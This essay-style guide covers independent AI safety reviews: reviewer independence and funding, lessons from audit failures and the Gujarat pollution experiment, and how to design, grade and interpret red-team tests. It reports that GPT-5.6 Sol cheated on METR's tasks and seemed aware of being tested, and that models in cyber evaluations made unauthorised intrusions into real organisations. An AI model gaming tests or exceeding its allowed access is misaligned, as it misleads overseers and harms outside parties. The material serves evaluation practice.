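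A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), lists gaps in the AEF-1 rules. The rules don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, and they let donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Better rules could close these gaps. Bak-Coleman also says the rules can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. That seems right, because disclosing a reviewer's dependence on access doesn't reduce it.

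Bak-Coleman goes too far when he calls these evaluations "clearly captured". In May 2026 METR publicly criticised a section of Anthropic's February risk report, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access than any other reviewer had. This suggests that Anthropic wanted more than flattery. But it is one company's behaviour in a year of close public attention, and METR's restraint about comparisons suggests that the pressure has some effect.

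### Two failures in finance

Credit-rating agencies show what happens when clients can shop for a lenient reviewer. Before the 2008 crash, banks packaged loans and paid an agency to rate how safe each package was. According to Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. Government certification didn't stop the agencies from being lenient.

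*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that measured bias in credit ratings. At one credit rating agency, the surveillance team judged complex loan packages more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

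Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, had a different conflict. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Accenture's business with Anthropic creates a similar temptation, though nobody has shown that it has affected Accenture's review.

Andersen's other clients left after Enron collapsed, so the firm did eventually suffer for its bad reputation, but only after investors had lost their money. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. A government would probably be even more reluctant to close one of the few organisations that can examine a frontier developer.

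After Enron, the US Congress created a nonprofit body to oversee auditors and restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on this conflict comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to submit an annual audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

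Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their sample, cost about $800. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around two large cities. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

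- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the re-check from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the re-checks. They then averaged these scores. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the rest $700.

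Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The auditors seem to have favoured readings that were legal but not suspiciously good.

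Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 23, to roughly 5 or 6. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme. This also counts against the view, from earlier research, that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

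About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants affect the estimate, and capping their highest readings shrinks the reduction to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations.

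The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Plants had good reason to respond this way. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than 50%.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent re-check, so the fear of being caught probably mattered too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor can simply pocket a higher fee, and re-checks do less good if leniency still wins clients.

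They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also note that two years may be too short to show whether the re-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

### How far this carries over to AI

The reform would probably help AI review too, but probably by less, because a less corrupt system has less to gain. Some Gujarat auditors were selling reports for $200 to $300, and there is no sign that METR or Apollo Research does anything comparable.

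Re-checking an AI review is also harder than re-checking an emissions test. Two chemists who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two competent red teams can attack the same model and find different flaws. A new finding by the second team therefore doesn't necessarily mean the first was careless or dishonest. Re-checks work better for narrower questions, such as whether the reviewer ran the reported tests and whether someone else gets the same scores on the same model version.

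Random assignment needs a pool of reviewers who could do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while a frontier developer would have a handful to choose from. A reviewer also needs weeks to learn how a developer works, and much of that effort would be wasted if someone else took over the next year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings like this one.

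The pollution results suggest that independent payment of reviewers may not make AI safer by itself. Plants cut their pollution where they expected a penalty. If a frontier developer faces no consequence for a bad report, better incentives for reviewers may make the report more honest without changing the developer's behaviour.

The insurer with the customer assistant could borrow most of the Gujarat design. Its internal audit department, rather than the team launching the assistant, could list three qualified firms and pick one at random. The insurer could fix the fee in advance and commit to two annual reviews, so that the firm can't lose the second by reporting harsh findings in the first. It could also pay another firm to repeat a fifth of the tests. And it should check that the fee is enough for the work. If two specialists are supposed to spend two weeks on the assistant and the quote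 wouldn't cover their salaries, the firm is probably planning to run an automated scanner instead.

### Should private verifiers compete for clients?

Several people have proposed a government-supervised market of private verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, supports one version, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic put forward a similar one in 2023. As Scholl summarises the idea, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license organisations to check whether developers met them. Developers could opt in, choose a verifier and receive partial protection from lawsuits if the verifier certified them. A verifier that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its licence.

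The main attraction of private verification is that verifiers could compete to find better ways of measuring safety, while elected governments would still decide how much safety to require. Freedman wrote that this would "insulate the facts" from the coercive choices of politics. Scholl doubts this, because evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics.

His more serious objection is that the verifiers would compete on speed and price instead. A developer wants a quick, cheap certificate, and some of its customers may not mind, because they wouldn't bear most of the harm if something went wrong. A verifier that did more than the minimum would lose business to one that didn't. The threat of losing a licence is weak if the consequences of bad certificates take ten years to appear, as Scholl says they did for the rating agencies.

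Supporters have some answers. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier could penalize a developer without dropping it as a client. In Fathom's version, according to Scholl, it couldn't, so its only real sanction would be to drop the developer and lose the income. Reputation may help too. In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat, and they think reputation works better in markets with few auditors. But they add that even in very concentrated US markets, reports have been unreliable when regulators weren't watching.

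Scholl rejects random assignment as a remedy, because verifiers who can't win clients have no reason to innovate. The Gujarat bonus suggests that verifiers could receive clients at random and still compete for higher pay, or for a larger share of assignments, by doing well in re-checks. This would reward accuracy, and a verifier couldn't win more work by charging less or being lenient.

Scholl is right about any scheme that lets developers choose their verifier freely. Such a scheme could be worse than having no certificates, because a certificate from a lenient verifier would also protect the developer from some of the lawsuits that might otherwise make it careful. The proposal looks much better with random assignment and regular re-checks, if people can agree on how to measure a verifier's accuracy.

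### Who could pay

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its paid review by Accenture, it said pooled or government funding would be better. The alternatives all have problems too.

| Who pays | Example | What could distort the review | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under review | Accenture at Anthropic, most commercial red teams | The company can pick a lenient firm or decline to renew | A fixed term of several years, and someone outside the product team choosing |
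| A pooled levy on developers | Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund | Companies may influence the fund or stop contributing | Compulsory contributions and an independent board |
| An insurer | Boiler inspection in 19th-century Germany | The insurer has little reason to care about harm its policy excludes | Laws that make developers liable for more of the harm |
| Donors | METR, AVERI | Donors may have stakes or strong views, and companies still control access | Many donors, who disclose their AI investments |
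| The state | The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Politicians can change an institute's budget or priorities | Long-term funding and a legal right of access |

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the reviewers, who would have to move to a different company after a set period. They estimate the contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Even $10 million a year would buy several AAL-2 audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $1 million or more each.

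This option is closest to the Gujarat system, and I expect it would do the most for independence if contributions were compulsory. If they were voluntary, the fund's managers would know that a developer unhappy with its reviewer could stop paying.

Insurers have a direct interest in accurate reviews, because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers cars and medical devices. Miles Brundage expects insurers to push AI companies and their business customers towards audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. But unlike a boiler explosion, a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands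 of businesses on the same day, and insurers may prefer to exclude such losses rather than investigate them.

Donations pay for much of the current review work on frontier models. METR's supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR's *Why donate?* now says that it can't accept any donation made or directed by employees of frontier developers. AVERI has taken money from such employees, whom Brundage describes as people who want more accountability. That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check a donor's motives, so METR's stricter rule is better.

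Some organisations have several sources of income. According to Epoch AI's *support us* page, the research group is funded mostly by grants and donations, but also has contracts with government agencies and with AI companies such as Google. A client should ask how much comes from each source, since "mostly" could mean 55% or 95%.

Commercial reviewers such as Faculty and Goodfire need paying customers. A deployer usually can't avoid relying on such a reviewer, and a firm with hundreds of clients can lose one without serious harm. Government institutes depend on policy instead. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that President Trump has praised AI companies for their "tremendous self-policing". A US developer that turned CAISI away might therefore not expect much trouble.

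### Skill and capacity

An independent reviewer who lacks the skill to find problems is of little use, and the people with the most relevant skill have often worked for AI companies. METR's founder spent three years at OpenAI, and Brundage spent about seven there. Barring everyone with such a past would make reviewers more independent but much less competent. Brundage and colleagues instead propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit work.

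There are also few reviewers. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* put METR's staff at 20 in March 2024. By November 2026, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy team. METR has placed six people at Anthropic, equal to almost a quarter of its technical staff, and there are several other frontier developers.

Money has become less of a constraint, at least for METR. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff. At that rate, $71 million would cover about 76 people for the same length of time. Hiring them may be harder. METR's founder said the main limit on its work was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made this worse.

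Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic has compared its embedded reviewers to bank examiners, but Krell told Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and a process refined over decades. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they reach, and "the rest is sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds reviewers as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns a security testing firm, was much more positive, because companies rarely volunteer this kind of access. Six people are far better than none, as long as readers don't mistake their report for a full audit.

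When no single reviewer has all the necessary skills, several can share the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia, so that a biology specialist and a computer security firm, for instance, could each cover their own part.

They also propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties. An "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees US financial auditors, would sit above the programme. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke a reviewer's accreditation. Koivula and Tlaie would also require reviewers to have a record in red-teaming and strong internal security before they qualify.

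Accreditation would help buyers who can't judge technical skill, but it isn't enough to keep reviewers honest. The Gujarat auditors and the rating agencies all had official approval. The overseer would also need to repeat some of the reviewers' work, as the engineering colleges did. The accreditation requirements would have to be loose enough at first for more than two or three organisations to meet them.

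Even a skilled reviewer can be a security risk. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR deserves credit for reporting this publicly. But a reviewer that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target, and a client should expect it to protect those secrets about as well as the developers do.

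### Questions to ask about a reviewer

Until a credible accreditation scheme exists, clients have to check reviewers themselves. These questions are useful before hiring a reviewer and when deciding how far to trust a published report.

- Who chose the reviewer, and does that person's bonus or launch date depend on the result?
- How much of the reviewer's income comes from the company, including consulting, resale and other contracts?
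- Can the company end the contract or withhold payment because it dislikes the findings?
- Does anyone on the team, or in their close family, own shares in the company or a rival?
- Has anyone on the team worked for the company in the past two years, or discussed a job there?
- If donors fund the reviewer, who are the largest, and what stakes do they have in AI companies?
- What does the reviewer get from the company for free, and which of its other projects would stop without it?
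- Has the reviewer ever given a client a seriously critical report, and did that client hire it again?
- Which named people will do the work, and for how many days each?
- Have those people tested a similar system, and can the client see a redacted report from that job?
- Can they test the software around the model as well as the model itself?
- Does the fee plausibly cover the hours promised?
- How does the reviewer protect confidential material, and what security incidents has it had?
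- Will anyone else repeat part of the work?

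## Running the tests and reading the results

A review usually starts with a threat model, a test plan and a trial run. The reviewer then runs the tests, grades the answers and rates the severity of each failure. The company checks the draft for factual errors, and the reviewer writes a conclusion. A mistake at an early step often produces a clean result, which few people have reason to question.

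### From threat model to trial run

A threat model describes who might cause what harm through a system, and how. For the insurer's assistant, it might include a thief who wants a customer's file, a customer who wants a refund they aren't owed, and an honest customer who gets a wrong answer about flood cover.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommend starting with the harm and working backwards to how someone could cause it. They work for Microsoft and drew on more than 80 operations against its products, so their account is evidence about red-teaming but not about outside review. They point out that the same model can do much more damage when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Which attacks are worth trying also depends on the model's abilities. A small model may not understand an instruction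 in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time.

Many threat models are too vague. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Bing Chat, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Some developers set a broad target, such as "harmful" behaviour, and hoped that testers would explore widely. But some testers who were short of time kept attacking the same area because it was easy to get harmful answers there. A client can recognise this problem by a long list of similar findings, hardly any of which concern the harms the client was originally worried about.

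The reviewer writes a test plan that sets out which tests to run for each claim, how many times to run them, and what result would refute the claim. A single refund of more than $200 without staff approval would refute the insurer's claim about refunds. For flood cover, the insurer might tolerate two slightly incomplete answers in 500 but no answer that promises cover the customer doesn't have. Both sides should agree on the plan before they see any results. If the reviewer can't name a result that would have changed the conclusion, the plan was too weak.

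The plan should also give testers resources similar to a real attacker's, including time, because a patient criminal is more likely to spend months than minutes on an attack. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers described red-teaming that lasted six or seven months before release.

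Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. If the insurer's engineers see the 200 questions in advance, they can correct those answers without fixing the cause of the errors. The reviewer can tell them what kinds of question to expect and keep the questions themselves private.

The trial run is a small batch of tests that checks the equipment. It should include a case that ought to fail, such as a copy of the assistant with its permission check switched off. If the reviewer's tools record a pass for that case, the grading or the logging is broken. Someone should also complete a few of the tasks by the intended route, to confirm that they can be solved that way. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a problem of this kind that AISI found in July 2026. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led AI agents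 to conclude wrongly that they could not solve a cybersecurity task without going outside its limits. Broken tasks can make a model look less capable than it is. A typical sign of a broken task is that every attempt stops at the same point.

### Drawing out what a system can do

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or only one attempt. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. It matters most when the claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous, because too little elicitation makes that claim look true.

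Suppose a model solves 5 of 50 hacking tasks with one attempt at each. It might solve 20 with ten attempts per task, better instructions and a search tool, and a criminal would certainly try more than once. The reviewer can add this kind of help in stages and record the score at each stage. If the score is still rising when time runs out, the final score depends more on the reviewer's budget than on the model's limits.

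Short deadlines make this worse. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Irregular, a testing firm, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, for evaluations that usually involve thousands of simulations.

Reviewers can put in more effort without using more sophisticated methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as attacks that optimise an input mathematically, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to produce illegal content when they typed the request, but often complied when the instructions were in an image. A reviewer who tested only typed requests would have rated that model much too favourably. The insurer's reviewer should therefore test uploaded documents as well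 as messages.

Microsoft's team uses its own free software, PyRIT, to generate attacks and send them in bulk. This lets the team estimate how often a failure occurs, which is useful because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. People still have to decide which harms to look for.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of being tested.

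Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour and told METR about it, and would probably have caught worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks nobody can rule that out with an ordinary test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

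A reviewer who can see the monitoring records from a model's everyday work can compare them with its behaviour in tests. If the model breaks rules noticeably less often in tests, it may be recognising that it is being tested. If the model's reasoning is also available, the reviewer can check it for remarks about being tested, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model may behave differently outside a test even if it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. He still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

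Test awareness is less of a concern for the insurer, because its assistant is unlikely to describe flood cover differently in a test. It would still be sensible to avoid obviously fake customer names, such as "Test User 7", and to base the questions on real conversations with the personal details removed.

### Grading and severity

Reviewers often use another AI model to grade answers, because there are too many for people to read. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this works well for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they relied on specialists. To check the grading, two people can independently grade the same 100 answers. If they disagree on 15 of them, a three-point difference between two versions of the assistant means very little.

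The rules for grading can matter even more than the grader's accuracy, as in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. A horizon of 11 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

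The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same test software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
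| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given, and beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in that row is so wide.

How to score cheating depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A company that wants honest work from the model should count cheating as failure. A reviewer who wants an upper limit on the model's abilities has some reason to look at the higher scores that result from counting cheating as success, since finding holes in test software is also an ability, but finding the answers to a long task doesn't show that the model can do it.

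METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That seems reasonable, but it means the conclusion depends more on OpenAI than readers would expect of an "evaluation". METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats, so another tester might get different figures from the same model.

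The insurer's reviewer faces similar choices on a smaller scale. An assistant that refuses every request will pass all the tests about stolen records, so the reviewer should also include ordinary requests and count refusing them as a failure.

After grading, the reviewer rates how serious each failure is. This is fairly easy for ordinary software flaws, which a tester can usually reproduce and explain. Harmful answers from a model are harder to rate, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, because the tester may not know how often a prompt works, why it works, or which similar prompts would also work. It helps to repeat each successful attack and report how often it succeeds. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

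Bullwinkel and colleagues also think that a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately provokes it. Without considering this, the insurer might rate a wrong answer about flood cover as minor because no attacker was involved, even though a family could lose its home and have no insurance to cover the loss.

The company usually wants lower severity ratings, while a tester who earns more for severe flaws wants higher ones. Each rating should come with a written reason that covers likelihood, damage and the effort required. A rating that drops between the draft and the final report without new evidence is a bad sign. It is also a bad sign if the report rates each flaw only on its own. The two software flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless until the team combined them.

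### The company's check and the conclusion

The company should see the draft before it is final, because reviewers make mistakes. The insurer might notice that the reviewer tested last month's version, or mistook a dummy payment for a real one. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions.

It is easy to confuse a correction, such as "you tested the wrong version", with an argument about judgement, such as "this is moderate, not severe". The reviewer can keep the two apart by taking comments only in writing, answering each one, and recording every change to the draft. Requests to remove confidential material belong in a separate list.

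OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions or tone as a result of their review. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An informal understanding depends on the company's goodwill and works only until the findings are bad enough that the company wants to use its rights, so the contract should state the limits of the check.

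In the conclusion, the reviewer should say for each claim whether the tests refuted it, failed to refute it after a stated amount of effort, or did not cover it, because an overall verdict of "safe" would not distinguish these outcomes.

The conclusion also needs conditions, because the system will change. Brundage and colleagues argue that a finding should lapse automatically once its key assumptions no longer hold. For the insurer, the finding about customer records could lapse when the supplier replaces the model, the assistant gets a new tool, or someone changes the database permissions. To catch changes by the supplier, the insurer could run the same 200 questions every week and call the reviewer if the answers shift.

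### What a clean result means

Suppose the reviewer runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 tests find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean tests can't show that. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

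| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Rare failures can be serious. Irregular reported in 2026 that AI models had attacked real targets in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, someone who ran 300 simulations would have had only a 3% chance of seeing such an attack.

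The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the reviewer wrote 10 scripts and reworded each one 30 times, and the assistant tends to pass or fail all versions of a script, the 300 tests provide little more information than 10 would. The upper limit is then about 26%. The calculation further assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

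The tests must also resemble the conversations the assistant will actually have, and a determined attacker's messages won't resemble random tests. For example, a phrase that makes the assistant reveal a customer's record might appear by chance in one message out of a million. Random tests will almost certainly miss it, and at 100,000 messages a day, ordinary customers will trigger it about once every ten days. But an attacker who finds the phrase after a weekend of trying can put it in every message and share it online. The failure rate for that attacker rises from one in a million to nearly 100%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

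For claims about attackers, the effort they spent is a better measure than their failure rate. "Two specialists with full documentation failed in 80 hours" is much more informative than "all 300 attacks failed". Bullwinkel and colleagues say security work should make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They cite research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. This is another reason for the insurer to protect its records with database permissions rather than rely on the model's refusals alone.

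The insurer also has to consider how often an attack can be reused. A thief is unlikely to spend $20,000 of effort to steal one $50 file, but might well spend it on a technique that opens 400,000 files.

### Estimating what remains unfound

When a review does find flaws, reviewers can roughly estimate how many remain by having two teams search separately and measuring how much their lists overlap, as explained earlier.

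Suppose the insurer's own testers report 40 flaws and the outsiders report 30, with 20 on both lists. Multiplying the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives the estimated total:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain.

This estimate is probably too low, because some flaws are harder to find than others. With the figures below, a system with 75 flaws would produce the same lists.

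| Kind of flaw | Actual number | Insiders find | Outsiders find | Both find | Nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| Difficult | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| All | 75 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

The easy flaws increase the overlap and make both teams look more thorough than they are. In this example, 25 flaws remain instead of the estimated 10, and nearly all of them are difficult. Flaws that neither team could find are worse, because they have no effect on the estimate. If nobody on either team speaks Polish, neither team will list a failure that occurs only in Polish, and the estimate will be 60 however many such failures there are.

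The estimate can also be too high. If the outsiders have read the insiders' list and deliberately look elsewhere, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total rises. The estimate also depends on how strictly reviewers judge whether two reports describe the same flaw. If a stricter judge finds 15 matches instead of 20, the estimated total rises from 60 to 80, and the estimated number of unfound flaws from 10 to 25. It is safer to treat the result as a rough minimum. A high estimate of remaining flaws gives the insurer good reason to pay for more testing, but a low estimate is only weak grounds for stopping.

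### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming comes close to this when companies and policymakers present it as an answer to every AI risk. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often gave few details about their fixes, so outsiders could hardly tell whether the fixes had worked. There was also no agreement on what counts as red-teaming.

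The decision to release the models doesn't prove much by itself. The developers may have fixed the problems well enough, or they may never have seriously considered stopping, and the record would look the same either way. Feffer and colleagues also point out that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicts of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to enforce it.

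They don't reject red-teaming, however. In every one of the six cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

The Microsoft team addresses part of the criticism. Its method is more specific than the ones Feffer and colleagues criticized, since the team identifies the system, the person who might cause harm, the weakness and the damage. The team also tests whole products instead of only models. In one case it found that a video application relied on an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources, and the product's engineers updated and isolated the component. Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds, which is much better than a single round because a repair can introduce new flaws.

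Bullwinkel and colleagues also claim less for red-teaming than its promoters do, writing that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete and that red-teaming is different from benchmark tests and can't replace them. But they describe only five cases in detail, chosen by the company that did the work, and they don't report how many flaws the team found overall or what share the engineers repaired. So their account is a good answer to the complaint that red-teaming is vague, but not to the complaint that it may have no consequences.

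Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, consider most current practice too narrow. They want red teams to start before anyone has built the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They also call red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, repairs the important ones and verifies the repairs. A buyer can therefore check a supplier that advertises its red-teaming by asking for one serious finding, what the engineers changed, and what happened when someone repeated the attack.

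### When tests do harm

Testing can harm people who have nothing to do with the system. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

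All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model continued even after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

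The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. A later, much larger search by Anthropic raised the count to four, all in the same partner's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

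Irregular's account doesn't quite match Anthropic's. Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic described a different scenario for each of its three incidents. Critics quoted by the security news site The Record were harsh about Irregular's post, which one called "full of excuses". The Record also suggested that Irregular may have contradicted itself by calling manual review insufficient and then promising more of it. This criticism is less convincing, because people who can't read everything can still catch some things that software misses.

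AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do at their most capable. In 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people outside the institute were vigilant.

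AISI's rate of about 8% of runs is hundreds of times higher than Irregular's 1 in 10,000. Neither figure is a general rate at which AI agents misbehave, because that rate depends too much on the task, the model and the controls. AISI has strong technical staff, so agents can clearly misbehave even in tests run by skilled testers.

The cases point to several safeguards for anyone who tests an AI agent:

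- Block everything except the addresses the test needs, and try to reach the outside world from the test machine before starting. A sentence in the prompt about having no internet access doesn't count as a barrier.
- Tell the agent which systems and methods are off limits. AISI had named the networks its agents could attack, but had not explained how they could use the internet.
- Check invented company names against real ones before every run, because someone may have registered the name since the last check.
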